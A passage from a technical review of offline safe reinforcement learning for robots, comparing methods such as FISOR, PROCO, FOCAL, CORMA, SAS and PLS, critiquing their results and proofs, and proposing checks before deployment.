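$$Q_h(s,a)\leftarrow(1-\gamma)\,h(s)+\gamma\max\Big\{h(s),\ \min_{a'}Q_h(s',a')\Big\}.$$

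Keswani and colleagues set h to −1 when safe and 25 in a violation. With γ = 0.99 and no way out of the corridor, Q_h is 25 in the hazard, 24.7 one step before it and 24.2 at the corridor's entrance. If the robot could turn off safely after entering, the minimum would come from that option and the value at the entrance would be −1. Q_h depends only on whether turning back is possible, unlike the cost critic's estimate, which depended on how often the policy turned back.

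Counting a violation as 25 instead of 1 lets the method detect an unavoidable violation further ahead. If the violation is k steps away, the update converges to −1 + 26γᵏ, which stays positive for up to 324 steps. With a value of 1, the result would turn negative after 68 steps and the state would look feasible.

Taking the minimum over actions can mislead offline, because the network may give an unrealistically low value to an action missing from the dataset. FISOR therefore fits a state value V_h using only the recorded actions. Its loss penalises V_h nine times as heavily for being above an action's value as for being below it, so V_h settles near the lowest of these actions' values.

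This makes the method cautious. Suppose half the recorded actions in a state have a value of −1 and half have a value of 25. The true minimum is −1, but the fitted value is 1.6, so the method marks the state as infeasible. With these values, about 74 per cent of the recorded actions must be safe before the state counts as feasible.

FISOR's policy is a diffusion model, which generates an action by gradually removing noise from a random one. Unlike a decision transformer, it takes no return target. In feasible states, it imitates only recorded actions with Q_h at or below zero and favours those with high estimated reward. In infeasible states, it ignores reward and favours actions with low Q_h. At deployment, it generates 16 actions and executes the one with the lowest Q_h.

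Zheng and colleagues tested FISOR on 26 DSRL tasks with cost limits of 5 or 10, which are stricter than the benchmark's usual ones. Its average cost was within the limit on every task. On the eight Bullet tasks, FISOR had an average cost of 0.10, compared with 2.09 for CDT, and an average reward of 0.39, compared with 0.63. When they replaced the worst violation with an ordinary sum of costs, the average reward on those tasks fell to about −0.03 because the sum marked too many states as infeasible. Two of the eight tasks also exceeded the limit.

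Training for infeasible states also seems essential. Without it, the cost in CarGoal1 rose from 0.83 to 4.00. But this test gave every example from those states a weight of zero, so the policy had no training there. The result doesn't show that minimising Q_h works better than plain imitation in infeasible states. Once the robot is inside a hazard, a two-valued h gives every action the same Q_h of 25, so minimising Q_h doesn't favour the quickest way out.

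FISOR's record of staying within the cost limit also depends on which tasks are tested. In Bai and colleagues' comparison, it exceeded the limit in six Safety Gymnasium tasks, with costs from 1.67 to 18.02, even though the limits were looser than in Zheng and colleagues' tests. None of those six tasks, four of which were Circle tasks, was among the 26 that Zheng and colleagues used.

### Data with almost no violations

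A method that learns feasibility from recorded violations fails when there are none, because every state then looks feasible. Xue and colleagues address this case with PROCO, which obtains the missing information from a written description of the hazard:

1. A language model receives the meaning of each number in the state, a description of the safety rule and an instruction to be stricter than the rule. It writes a cost function as a program.
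2. A check runs this function on up to 100 recorded violations, all of which it must label unsafe, and on the safe data, where the share it labels unsafe must fall within a set range. If it fails, the language model receives the results and tries again.
3. A group of learned world models imagines short trajectories that start from recorded states, with noise added to the actions. PROCO keeps only those in which the cost function reports a violation.
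4. The feasibility critic trains on the recorded and imagined steps together. For imagined steps, it uses the worst next state that any of the world models predicts.

The policy and the reward critic still train only on recorded data. In the paper's tests, using imagined data for them as well reduced reward.

The strict cost function reduces how far ahead the world models must predict. If a robot is 0.3 metres from a hazard and can't stop in time, the models would normally have to predict 0.3 metres of travel before the violation appears. If the function labels everything within 0.2 metres of the hazard as unsafe, they only have to predict 0.1 metres, which leaves less room for errors to build up. Longer imagined trajectories reduced safety in the navigation tasks, where the dynamics are harder to learn, but made little difference in the speed-limit tasks.

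Xue and colleagues removed every violation from 17 Safety Gymnasium datasets and set the cost limit to zero. They divided costs by 10 for scoring and counted a result of at most 1 as safe.

| Method | Reward | Cost | Safe tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation | 0.36 | 4.44 | 0 of 17 |
| CDT | 0.57 | 7.84 | 1 of 17 |
| CCAC, a conservative cost critic | 0.08 | 12.55 | 3 of 17 |
| FISOR | 0.50 | 10.70 | 0 of 17 |
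| FISOR with PROCO | 0.14 | 0.60 | 15 of 17 |

CDT's result is unsurprising because its cost label was zero in every training example. FISOR, which had the best safety record in its own paper, did worse than plain imitation. Adding PROCO reduced FISOR's cost by more than 90% and made two other methods much safer. A feasibility critic trained with PROCO almost never classified a state as feasible when a critic trained on many real violations classified it as infeasible.

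Much of this safety may come from policies that do very little. In nine of the 17 tasks, FISOR with PROCO had a reward below 0.1, on a scale where 0 is the worst recorded return. The result also depends on the language model. GPT o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro performed similarly, while DeepSeek R1 gave less safe policies. The check in step 2 can only catch mistakes about the kinds of violation in its 100 examples, so it would miss a hazard that both the written description and the examples omit.

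### Can an offline critic be trusted near a limit?

The original decision transformer has no critic because choosing actions by a critic's estimates favours actions whose estimates are wrong. A fixed cost limit makes this problem worse.

Suppose the cost limit is 20 and each of ten candidate actions would lead to a cost of 22. The critic is right on average, but its estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 3. Each estimate has a 25 per cent chance of falling below 20, so the chance that at least one unsafe action passes is about 95 per cent, and it rises with more candidates.

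Small errors can also add up in a critic based on sums. An underestimate of 0.02 per step amounts to 20 over 1,000 steps, which is the entire threshold. Discounting with γ = 0.99 caps the accumulated error at 2, but also gives distant costs very little weight.

Several studies report such problems in practice. Bhargava and colleagues describe conventional offline methods as often unstable and highly sensitive to their settings. In SaFormer's torque tests without discounting, two critic-based methods exceeded all three limits, though by only 1 to 4 per cent. The gap was much larger in Bai and colleagues' Safety Gymnasium tests. BCQ-Lag, which combines reward and cost critics with an adaptive penalty, had an average cost of 3.59, whereas imitating the compliant recordings gave 0.74. Zheng and colleagues attribute this kind of failure to training the critics, the policy and the penalty together,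 which lets a small error in one spread to the others.

RCDT also trains these parts together, but its imitation term keeps the policy close to the data, where the critic is more reliable. SaFormer avoids the Bellman equation. Its costs were steadier with large batches of candidates than with small ones, the opposite of what the ten-action example predicts, perhaps because torque is easy to estimate. FISOR trains its critics before its policy and needs only the sign of Q_h. Because Q_h is −1 for safe states and 25 for doomed ones, the critic would have to underestimate a doomed state's value by a large amount before the state looked safe.

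The most recent response, FOCAL (Keswani et al., November 2026), trains two feasibility critics and uses the higher estimate. In the ten-action example, requiring two independent critics to agree that an action is safe would lower the chance of accepting an unsafe action from 95 to 48 per cent. Critics trained on the same data are likely to share some errors, so the real benefit would be smaller.

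FOCAL also changes how critic errors reach the policy. FISOR weights each recorded action by the exponential of its estimated advantage divided by a constant called the temperature. If the estimate has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of twice the temperature, the average weight is 7.4 times too large, and a few overrated actions can dominate training. FOCAL instead moves each action slightly in the direction the critic rates as better. Keswani and colleagues prove that the variance of this update grows only in proportion to the variance of the critic's error. Their proof for the exponential method leaves out the cap that FISOR puts on its weights, but in their tests on two tasks, a capped version exceeded the safety limit several times during training, while FOCAL's update did not.

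FOCAL's average cost was within the limit in all 26 tasks tested, and its reward was higher than FISOR's on Safety Gymnasium (0.47 against 0.33) and Bullet Safety Gym (0.54 against 0.39). On MetaDrive, the rewards were about equal, but FOCAL's average cost was 0.70 and FISOR's 0.25.

At least one training run also failed despite a low average cost. In CarGoal2, FOCAL's cost averaged 0.65 across three runs, with a standard deviation of 1.10. Because costs cannot be negative, one run must have averaged nearly 1.9 times the limit. A developer who trained the model only once might have deployed the one from that run.

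### Several limits at once

Real robots usually have more than one safety rule. Ni, You and colleagues (2026) argue in *CORMA* that a separate critic for each rule pulls the policy in conflicting directions, and that adding one cost token per rule makes a transformer slow and unreliable. Their method has no cost critic and replaces the transformer with Mamba, a sequence model whose computing time grows linearly with input length instead of quadratically.

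For each rule, a small network called an expert learns which returns-to-go are realistic within that rule's remaining budget. It trains on recordings that combine a low cost for that rule with a high return. Each expert outputs a normal distribution with mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ², and another network, the router, gives it a weight αᵢ. CORMA multiplies the weighted distributions together, which gives a target return with mean

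$$\mu=\frac{\sum_i\alpha_i\mu_i/\sigma_i^2}{\sum_i\alpha_i/\sigma_i^2}.$$

The result is a compromise between the experts, but meeting every limit requires following the strictest one. Suppose the collision expert predicts a return of 40 with variance 25, and the speed expert predicts 60 with variance 100. With equal weights, the target is 44, which is higher than the collision expert's prediction. The router can correct this by giving the collision expert nearly all the weight, but it is trained only to predict the recorded returns, with no term for cost.

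Ni and colleagues tested ten settings. In all of them the agent had to avoid collisions or boundaries and not go too fast, and in eight it also had to not go too slowly. They scored each method by its worst normalised cost over the rules.

| Method | Settings with every rule within its limit |
|---|---|
| CORMA | 10 of 10 |
| CORMA with a transformer | 6 of 10 |
| CORMA without experts | 4 of 10 |
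| CORMA with one expert for all rules | 0 of 10 |
| CCAC, a conservative cost critic | 7 of 10 |
| CDT adapted to several rules | 1 of 10 |

CORMA's worst costs ranged from 0.89 to 0.98, so it met every limit with little to spare. After a similar adaptation, CoPDT, Xue and colleagues' earlier method for choosing the return target, also met all the limits in only one setting. The separate experts clearly matter. But CCAC's seven successes weaken the argument against cost critics, since it did better than every other sequence model in the table. However, CCAC was the least safe method in PROCO's tests, where the training data contained no violations, so a critic's performance may depend more on the data than on the number of rules.

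Without a critic, CORMA can also treat lucky runs as safe. In the careful-and-fast data, an expert would train on the fast runs that happened not to crash, and so would set the dangerous target of 10.

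## Can a trained model be made safer at deployment without retraining?

The methods in the previous section all change how the model is trained. After training, a developer can still change the recent history and the requested totals given to the model. Self-Alignment for Safety (SAS), the method for which Han and colleagues built their world model, adds an invented piece of history. Provably Lifetime Safe reinforcement learning (PLS) instead searches for requested totals that lead to safe behavior.

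### How SAS builds a prompt

SAS does its work before the robot moves. It relies on the energy described earlier, which is low for state-action pairs that the imagined trajectories visit often and high for rare ones. With the default settings, it works as follows:

1. The model imagines five trajectories from the robot's real starting state.
2. A program finds the highest energy in each trajectory and keeps the trajectory where this peak is lowest.
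3. It cuts out the five steps that end at the peak. These steps are the first prompt.
4. The model imagines five more trajectories, this time with the first prompt in its input.
5. The program counts how many steps of each new trajectory meet a "descent" condition, and keeps the trajectory with the highest count.
6. It again cuts out the five steps that end at the energy peak. The robot starts the real episode with these steps in its input.

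If the five peaks in step 2 are 4.6, 3.0, 2.3, 2.1 and 1.6, SAS keeps the trajectory with the 1.6 peak. If that peak occurs at timestep 40, timesteps 36 to 40 become the first prompt. The procedure doesn't use recorded costs, but it needs extra computation for ten imagined trajectories.

The descent condition uses the score G from the PointGoal1 maps, and requires that G does not rise from one step to the next. In the proof of their safety bound, Han and colleagues approximate the score as

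$$G(s_t,a_t)=E^{*}-E(s_t,a_t),$$

where E* is the lowest of the five peaks from step 2. Since E* is the same at every step, G falls exactly when the energy E rises. By this formula, a step meets the condition when the next state-action pair is at least as rare as the present one, which is close to the opposite of what one would want. Path A in the earlier example, with energies of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 4.6, meets the condition at every step even though it ends somewhere the recorded robots almost never went. A robot that recovered from a rare state to a common one would fail it.

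The second stage nevertheless seems to help, although the theory behind the condition does not explain why. When Han and colleagues removed the stage, cost rose in all three tasks they tried.

### Why a prompt can change behaviour

A trained model can produce a different action from a different input without any change to its weights. This doesn't explain why including five invented steps in the input should make the action safer.

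Han and colleagues answer with Bayesian inference. The recordings come from many policies, so a model that predicts actions well must infer from the history which kind of policy it is continuing. Suppose half the recordings come from careful drivers, who brake at a certain point 90 per cent of the time, and half from reckless ones, who brake there 30 per cent of the time. With no history, the best prediction is a 60 per cent chance of braking. After a five-step prompt in which each step is twice as likely under a careful driver as under a reckless one, the odds are 2⁵, or 32 to 1, in favour of a careful driver, and the predicted chance of braking rises to 88 per cent.

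In the paper's notation, a prompt of K steps multiplies the weight of each candidate policy θ by

$$e^{K r_K(\theta)},\qquad r_K(\theta)=\frac1K\log\frac{p(\text{prompt}\mid\theta)}{p(\text{prompt}\mid\theta^{*})},$$

where θ* is the policy that produced the prompt. In the example, the reckless driver's weight is multiplied by 1/32. As the prompt gets longer, every policy that differs detectably from θ* drops out.

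If this account is right, longer prompts should work better. But in tests with prompts of 3, 5 and 10 steps, each length had the lowest cost in some cases and the highest in others, and joining five prompts together raised the cost. The plain model also has only a 20-step window, so the prompt drops out within the first 20 steps of a 1,000-step episode unless the program holds it in place. Once it drops out, it can affect the robot's behavior only through the course the robot has already taken.

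Even if the account is right, a prompt can only select among behaviours the model has learned, so it cannot produce a manoeuvre that is missing from the recordings. It also selects careful driving only if that is what the energy rewards.

The selection can also favour lucky trajectories. In the careful-and-fast example, the fast action crashes 30 per cent of the time. Suppose the user requests a return of 10 and the world model reproduces this crash rate. All five imagined trajectories then use the fast action, and the chance that at least one avoids a crash is 99.8 per cent. Successful runs are more common than crashes, so they have lower energy, and SAS keeps one of them. The prompt then contains a run in which the fast action worked, as the matching recordings did.

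### Results on twelve tasks

Han and colleagues tested SAS on the Goal, Push and Button tasks of Safety Gymnasium, with both a plain decision transformer and the constrained version (CDT). For the plain model, they also tried choosing the prompt at random and using the trajectory with the *highest* energy peak. The table averages their results over the twelve tasks. The fourth column gives the share of episodes with any cost, which they report only for the plain model.

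| Model and prompt | Reward | Normalised cost | Episodes with any cost | Tasks within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, no prompt | 0.37 | 1.24 | 89% | 4 |
| Plain, SAS | 0.40 | 1.03 | 87% | 5 |
| Plain, random prompt | 0.39 | 1.13 | 90% | 5 |
| Plain, highest-energy prompt | 0.37 | 1.17 | 88% | 5 |
| CDT, no prompt | 0.39 | 1.18 | – | 3 |
| CDT, SAS | 0.39 | 0.90 | – | 9 |

For the plain model, a random prompt also produces more than half of the reduction in cost. Even a prompt chosen by the opposite rule lowers the average cost. In PointGoal1, the task Han and colleagues use to illustrate their method, the opposite rule gave the lowest cost of the four (0.99, against 1.19 for SAS). One possible but untested reason is that a decision transformer normally starts an episode with no history, and any plausible history helps it drive consistently.

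The choice of prompt seems to matter somewhat. SAS had a lower cost than the random prompt in eleven of the twelve tasks, though usually by a small margin. The comparison of averages also depends heavily on PointGoal2, where the cost fell from 2.63 to 1.78 with SAS and to 1.81 with a random prompt. Without that task, the random prompt accounts for about a third of the reduction. In Han and colleagues' table, random prompts had a higher cost than no prompt in only three tasks, although they write that this often happens in half of them.

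The share of episodes with any violation barely changed. Since average cost fell, the robot usually still enters a hazard but spends less time there or enters fewer hazards. This helps meet a limit on average cost but does little to satisfy a rule that allows no violations. The share of episodes with a violation fell from 67 to 48 per cent in CarPush1 but rose from 67 to 77 per cent in PointPush1.

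CDT improves more, and its average cost falls below the limit. However, three of the nine tasks within the limit have a cost of 0.98, and the cost in PointGoal1 rose from 1.12 to 1.27. When Bai and colleagues retrained CDT, its cost in individual tasks changed as much as it does with SAS, so the average is more reliable than the result for any single task. Han and colleagues did not try random prompts with CDT, so we don't know how much of the improvement comes from the selection.

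The best results are on the four Circle tasks of Safety Gymnasium, where several methods from the earlier sections failed. With SAS, CDT's cost fell from 1.73 to 0.52 in CarCircle1 and from 2.53 to 0.62 in CarCircle2, with a moderate loss of reward. The plain model with SAS exceeded the cost limit in all four tasks.

On the eight tasks of Bullet Safety Gym, SAS lowered CDT's average cost from 1.04 to 0.37 but halved its reward, from 0.68 to 0.34. That drop in reward does not fit the paper's summary that SAS maintains or improves return. The plain model with SAS exceeded the cost limit on all eight tasks. The conference poster by Han and colleagues leaves the table cells for those results blank.

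SAS also helped simulated walking robots stay upright. With data from a mediocre policy, the share of episodes in which a humanoid robot failed early dropped from 97 to 87 per cent, and its score rose from 40.5 to 50.6. The method is probably better suited to preventing falls than to avoiding hazards, because a robot that is about to fall is in a state that good walkers rarely visit.

### The comparison with FISOR

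An appendix compares CDT with SAS against FISOR, the method that trains a new policy to stay in feasible states. Its FISOR figures for Safety Gymnasium are wrong. Zheng and colleagues, who developed FISOR, did not test the Point robot, and most of the appendix's Point figures match other rows of their results.

| Task in the comparison | Reward and cost given for FISOR | Matching row in the original results |
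|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 and PointGoal2 | 0.30 / 0.35 | Average over nine Safety Gymnasium tasks |
| PointPush1 | 0.49 / 0.83 | CarGoal1 |
| PointPush2 | 0.44 / 0.11 | None |
| PointButton1 and PointButton2 | 0.01 / 0.58 | CarButton2 |

Both papers tested the Car robot in six Goal, Push and Button tasks, which the appendix leaves out. CDT with SAS had an average reward of 0.36 and an average normalised cost of 0.87, while FISOR had 0.16 and 0.53. SAS earned more than twice the reward, but under much looser cost limits. Zheng and colleagues allowed FISOR a total cost of 10, while Han and colleagues averaged SAS's results over limits of 20, 40 and 80. The gap in actual cost was therefore much wider than the normalised figures suggest.

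The appendix's FISOR figures for Bullet Safety Gym do match the original. Han and colleagues conclude that CDT with SAS generally earns more reward at a higher cost. On these eight tasks, though, FISOR had the lower cost every time and the higher reward in five. Its average reward was 0.39, against 0.35 for CDT with SAS, even though its cost limit was only 5. (The paper's two tables of Bullet results give somewhat different figures for CDT with SAS. FISOR comes out ahead on average with either.)

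FISOR needs cost labels and a full training run, so it does not help a developer who has only a finished model. Based on these results, developers who can still choose a method have little reason to train a decision transformer and add prompts afterwards, unless reward matters much more to them than the margin of safety.

### What the probability bound covers

Han and colleagues also prove a bound on the chance that the selected trajectory leaves a region 𝓡, which contains the state-action pairs with an energy between c₁ and c₂. With N trajectories in the first stage, M in the second and T steps in each, the bound is

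$$\Pr[\text{leaves }\mathcal R]\ \le\ \Big(\frac{\bar E}{c_2}\Big)^{NT}+\exp\Big(-\frac{2M}{T}\Big(\frac{\kappa' w}{L}\Big)^{2}\Big).$$

Ē is the average energy in the dataset, w is the width of the region's energy range (c₂ − c₁), L is the most that G can change in one step, and κ′ is a scaling constant. This constant is κ in the paper, but κ is the cost threshold here.

The first term starts from Markov's inequality, by which a nonnegative quantity exceeds c₂ with probability at most its average divided by c₂. The proof then assumes that all NT imagined pairs are independent draws from the dataset and raises this probability to the power NT. Successive states of a robot are nearly identical, so they are far from independent. Han and colleagues note that similar bounds hold under weaker conditions.

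A more serious problem is that the power NT gives the probability that *every* imagined pair has a high energy, whereas a trajectory leaves the region as soon as one of its pairs has a high energy. Suppose each pair independently has a 1 per cent chance of a high energy, and SAS imagines five trajectories of 100 steps. With this exact probability in place of Markov's estimate, the first term is 0.01⁵⁰⁰, or 10⁻¹⁰⁰⁰. But the chance that a given trajectory contains at least one high-energy pair is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63 per cent, and the chance that all five do is 10 per cent. With 1,000-step trajectories, the chance that all five do rises to 99.98 per cent, while the first term shrinks further.

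The second term has a similar flaw. It uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound the total number of steps that fail the descent condition, but the inequality only limits how far that total is likely to rise above its average. If the condition fails on average at half of 1,000 steps, about 500 failures are expected, so the inequality cannot show that 20 or more failures are unlikely.

The ablations do not support the bound either. Under the formula, more imagined trajectories should make SAS safer, but raising the number from 5 to 100 made no significant difference, and in PointGoal1 the cost went up.

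Even a corrected bound would not show that the robot stays within a safety limit. The bound covers imagined trajectories, so it would apply to the real robot only as far as the world model is accurate. It also measures whether trajectories stay near common data, which may not be safe.

### Searching for safe targets

PLS takes a more direct approach by running the robot and measuring the cost. In *A Provable Approach for End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Miyaguchi and colleagues (2025) train a CDT on recordings, then keep its weights fixed and adjust only two numbers, the requested return and the requested cost.

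Changing the targets can work because the gap between requested and achieved totals is a stable property of a trained model. If a model incurs a cost of 45 with a cost target of 20, but a cost of 18 with a different pair of return and cost targets, the user can use the second pair. The difficulty is finding that pair without trying too many dangerous ones.

Wachi and colleagues first show why a search is reasonable. Let z be the requested pair, J(z) the achieved averages, H the episode length and n the number of recordings. Under their assumptions, for large n,

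$$J(z)\approx z+\frac{H^2}{\sqrt n}\,F(z),$$

up to a small bias, where F is a random function that is smooth under suitable conditions. The assumptions resemble those of Brandfonbrener and colleagues: a nearly deterministic task, data that cover the requested pair, and a network that can represent the right policy. The theorem also allows small continuous noise in rewards and costs, and it limits errors in both directions, so it covers costs above the target as well as below.

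It does not show that the gap is small, because with 2,000 recordings of 1,000 steps, H²/√n is about 22,000, while no total can exceed 1,000 if each step's reward and cost are at most 1. The search needs the smoothness, because if the cost changes gradually with the targets, a measurement at one pair is informative about nearby pairs.

PLS captures this with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that takes a few measured points of an unknown function and predicts the rest. For each untested pair z it gives a mean μ(z) and a standard deviation σ(z), and σ grows with distance from the measured points. PLS uses one such model for return and one for cost, and proceeds as follows:

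1. It starts from pairs of targets that the user already knows to be safe.
2. It runs the robot for 20 episodes with one pair, then updates both models with the average return and cost.
3. It marks further pairs as safe if a pessimistic estimate of their cost is below the limit.
4. Among the safe pairs that could help to enlarge the safe set, it tests the one with the most uncertain cost, and repeats from step 2.
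5. Once little uncertainty is left, it tests the safe pairs that might give the highest return, and finally settles on one of them.

The pessimistic estimate is μ(z) + ασ(z), with

$$\alpha=\sqrt{2\log\frac{|\mathcal Z|\,j^2\pi^2}{6\Delta}}.$$

Here |𝒵| is the number of candidate pairs, j is the number of the current test, Δ is the accepted probability of failure, and π is the mathematical constant (about 3.14). With 1,000 candidates, a 5 per cent probability of failure and ten tests, α is about 5.5. If the cost limit is 20, PLS may try a pair with a predicted cost of 12 and a standard deviation of 1, because the upper estimate is 12 + 5.5 × 1 = 17.5. With a standard deviation of 2, the estimate rises to 23, and PLS must first test a pair closer to those already tested.

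### What PLS guarantees

The main theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − Δ, every pair PLS tries, both during the search and as its final choice, has an average cost within the limit. A second theorem states that PLS finds a nearly optimal pair among those it can reach safely. Wachi and colleagues point out that the policy may still not be nearly optimal, since no choice of targets can produce behaviour the model never learned.

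The guarantee requires a safe starting pair of return and cost targets. Wachi and colleagues consider this a mild assumption because a user can request a small return and a small cost, but their results show that a small cost target alone is not enough. In AntCircle, with the return target held at the highest return in the data, CDT had a normalised cost of 0.79 when the cost target was 40 and 2.23 when it was 20. The total cost therefore rose from about 32 to about 45 when the target was lowered. The researchers started the PLS search in this task from cost targets between 0 and 5 and return targets between 250 and 300. A developer without a simulator would need some other evidence that such a range is safe.

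The Gaussian process must also model the cost correctly. The published rule for extending the safe set uses a constant L, the most that cost can change per unit of distance between two pairs, but the experiments set L to zero. Taken literally, the rule would then accept every candidate as soon as one was safe, so the program presumably checks each candidate's own pessimistic cost estimate. This check gives the same guarantee, but only if the assumed smoothness and noise are right. Wachi and colleagues acknowledge that accurate models are not always feasible and that "a small number of unsafe deployments may occur".

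The noise model assumes that measurement errors follow a normal distribution, so rare disasters are a particular problem for it. Suppose a policy has a cost of 300 in one episode out of ten and no cost otherwise. Its average cost is 30, above a limit of 20. There is a 12 per cent chance (0.9²⁰) that 20 test episodes include no bad one, in which case PLS would record a cost of zero.

### What PLS achieved

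Wachi and colleagues tested PLS on nine tasks and trained each method five times. The table compares PLS with CDT under the usual targets, which are the highest return in the data and a cost equal to the limit.

| Cost limit | Method | Reward | Normalised cost | Tasks within the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | CDT | 0.72 | 0.68 | 7 of 9 |
| 20 | PLS | 0.74 | 0.58 | 9 of 9 |
| 40 | CDT | 0.75 | 0.69 | 8 of 9 |
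| 40 | PLS | 0.78 | 0.54 | 9 of 9 |

The search corrects both excessive cost and excessive caution. With a limit of 20, it reduced AntCircle's cost from 2.23 to 0.77, while the reward fell only slightly, from 0.47 to 0.41. In the Hopper speed-limit task, where CDT was needlessly cautious, PLS let the cost rise from 0.12 to 0.42 and increased the reward from 0.68 to 0.83.

CDT was already within the limit in most of these tasks, so there were few failures to fix. Five were Run and Circle tasks from Bullet Safety Gym, and four were speed-limit tasks. None required a robot to navigate among hazards, where CDT does worst in the larger comparisons. PLS also had an advantage over the other methods because only it could test its settings in the environment.

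Testing ten pairs this way requires 200 real episodes, or 200,000 steps if each episode lasts 1,000 steps. That is far less than online training usually requires, but a hospital would still have to take it seriously.

In return, PLS can detect selection by luck. In the careful-and-fast example, suppose the limit is an average of 0.1 crashes per episode and the search starts from a requested return of 8 at zero cost. PLS measures a return of 8 and no crashes. If it later tries a requested return of 10, it will see about six crashes in 20 episodes and reject that target. But the smoothness assumption can fail in this example. If the model switches abruptly from the careful to the fast action somewhere between 8 and 10, PLS can't predict the switch from measurements on the careful side and detects it only after crashes occur.

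### What each method must know in advance

| | SAS | PLS |
|---|---|---|
| Cost information | None | Cost labels in training, and measured costs in every test |
| Safe starting point | None | At least one pair of targets known to be safe |
| Model of the environment | A world model that predicts next states | None |
| Assumption that carries the safety argument | Common behaviour is safe, and the world model is accurate | Cost varies smoothly with the targets, and the noise model is right |
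| Real episodes before normal use | None | 20 for each pair tested |

SAS requires less, but it gives the developer no way to tell whether it has worked. If the driving that is common in the data is dangerous, SAS still produces a prompt, and the procedure doesn't measure the resulting cost. A mistaken assumption in PLS usually shows up in the measured costs, but only after the robot has incurred them.

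These methods also differ in how easy the final system is to test. *Inference Time Policy Optimization for Offline RL with Differentiable World Models* (2026) presents a method that updates the policy while it is running, and acknowledges that this makes the policy "harder to audit than a fixed pretrained policy". SAS changes no weights but has a similar drawback, because its prompt depends on the starting state and on random draws, so two episodes from the same start can run with different prompts. PLS uses the same weights and the same two initial targets in every episode once its search is finished.

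Neither method adapts automatically when the environment changes. Han and colleagues present SAS as a response to differences between the training data and the real environment, but the only new information it receives is the starting state. If the floor has become slippery, the world model still simulates the old floor. Their tests did not include such a change, because they used the same simulated tasks that produced the recordings. With PLS, a change makes the earlier measurements outdated. The developer can repeat the search, but starting it from the pair of targets that was safe on the old floor may no longer be safe.

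## What should be established before deployment where safety constraints matter?

A passing DSRL score means only that a policy's average cost was within the threshold. The table describes three policies, each tested for 100 episodes, that would all pass with a threshold of 20.

| Costs in the 100 episodes | Normalised cost | Episodes with any cost | Average cost of the 10 worst episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
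| 18 in every episode | 0.90 | 100% | 18 |
| 0 in 95 episodes, 300 in the other five | 0.75 | 5% | 150 |
| 0 in 99 episodes, 180 in the other one | 0.09 | 1% | 18 |

### Which limit suits which harm?

A limit on the average suits small, reversible harms that add up, such as wear on a motor or short delays at a junction, but not every quantity that adds up. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of an electric car that must reach a charging station before its battery runs out. Energy left over from one trip doesn't help a car stranded on another, so the limit on energy use has to apply to each trip.

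When harm is irreversible, the probability of any violation should have a limit, because no number of safe episodes makes up for a fatal collision. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that conventional algorithms assume every state can eventually be reached from every other, which is false if the agent can't recover from a catastrophic action. The limit should cover the whole period of use, because a 1 per cent chance of a crash per episode becomes a 63 per cent chance of at least one crash over 100 independent episodes.

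The last column of the table estimates *conditional value at risk*, the average cost of the worst episodes. Limiting this value suits harm that is recoverable but varies greatly in size, such as network outages. Such a limit would reject the second policy but accept the third, whose single bad episode had a cost nine times the threshold.

A strict enough limit on the average number of violating steps also limits the probability of a violation. The chance of at least one violation is never greater than the expected number of violating steps, so an average of at most 0.01 such steps per episode guarantees a chance of at most 1 per cent. That limit is 2,000 times stricter than a threshold of 20, and it is stricter than necessary, since the third policy violates the rule in only 1 per cent of episodes but averages 1.8 violating steps. A formula in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement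 Learning* (2026) implies that, with discounting at γ = 0.99 over 1,000-step episodes, the limit must be about 2,300 times tighter still to keep the guarantee.

These measures also give conflicting results in practice. *Temporal Logic Specification-Conditioned Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Guo, Zhou and Li, 2024) tested several methods on Circle tasks, with a rule that a robot must not stay out of bounds for more than five steps. The constrained decision transformer (CDT) had an average cost of 2.23 but obeyed the rule in only 49 per cent of episodes. CPQ, a method with a conservative cost critic, had a higher average cost of 5.73 but obeyed the rule in 72 per cent. Similarly, prompts from Self-Alignment for Safety lowered average cost, but 87 per cent of episodes still had some violation.

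Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, measured cost in the worst tenth of episodes for agents trained by trial and error. In PointGoal1, with a cost budget of 25, one algorithm had an average cost of 19, but its worst tenth averaged 139. Under stricter training, across four kinds of constraint, the return fell towards zero while the worst tenth still averaged above about 130. On speed-limit tasks, however, several methods brought the worst tenth within budget and kept a high return. None of these agents was a decision transformer, but the results are a reason not to assume that a lower cost target will remove the worst episodes from a navigation task.

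### Checks that follow from the causes of failure

The first four checks below mainly need the recordings and the trained model. The last two require running the policy, preferably in a simulator first.

| Question | Measurement | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Do the recordings include the relevant costs, and does the model use them? | Review a sample of episodes for unlabelled harm, then change only the requested cost and compare the model's actions | Unlabelled violations, or actions that hardly change |
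| How random are outcomes after the same action? | Group recordings with similar histories and the same action, and measure the spread of later rewards and costs | The same action leads sometimes to a high return and sometimes to a violation |
| How many trajectories reach the requested reward and cost together? | Count them for each type of starting state | Only a handful, or none |
| Are near-misses and recoveries in the data? | Count complete manoeuvres in which the robot came close to a violation and escaped | Recordings that stay far from danger or end as soon as it appears |
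| Does measured cost follow the target? | Vary the cost target at several fixed return targets | Cost stays flat, or changes mainly with the return target |
| Do results hold in longer episodes? | Compare violations per step in episodes of 100, 300 and 1,000 steps | The rate rises with length |

DSRL provides a cost for every step, but in a new application someone has to define that cost. In *Certified Safety Curation*, Haroon and Fleming (2026) study a case where people can only compare short clips and judge whether whole episodes exceeded the budget. They train a network on the comparisons to score trajectories, then use a statistical test on 200 yes-or-no judgements to decide whether to approve the highest-scoring ones for training. At the usual settings, the test has at most a 10 per cent chance of approving a selection in which more than a quarter of the trajectories exceed the budget.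 It approved a selection on four of 15 tasks.

CDT benefited from this filtering. When Haroon and Fleming retrained it on approved selections, all 36 runs stayed within budget. But when the test allowed up to 40 per cent of the trajectories to exceed the budget, CDT failed with at least one selection on every navigation task. They explain that imitation averages over the unsafe minority, while return conditioning selects for it. Even a clean dataset does not guarantee a safe policy. In a swimming task, only 14.5 per cent of the selected trajectories exceeded the budget of 20, but a policy trained to imitate the selection had an average cost of 59.

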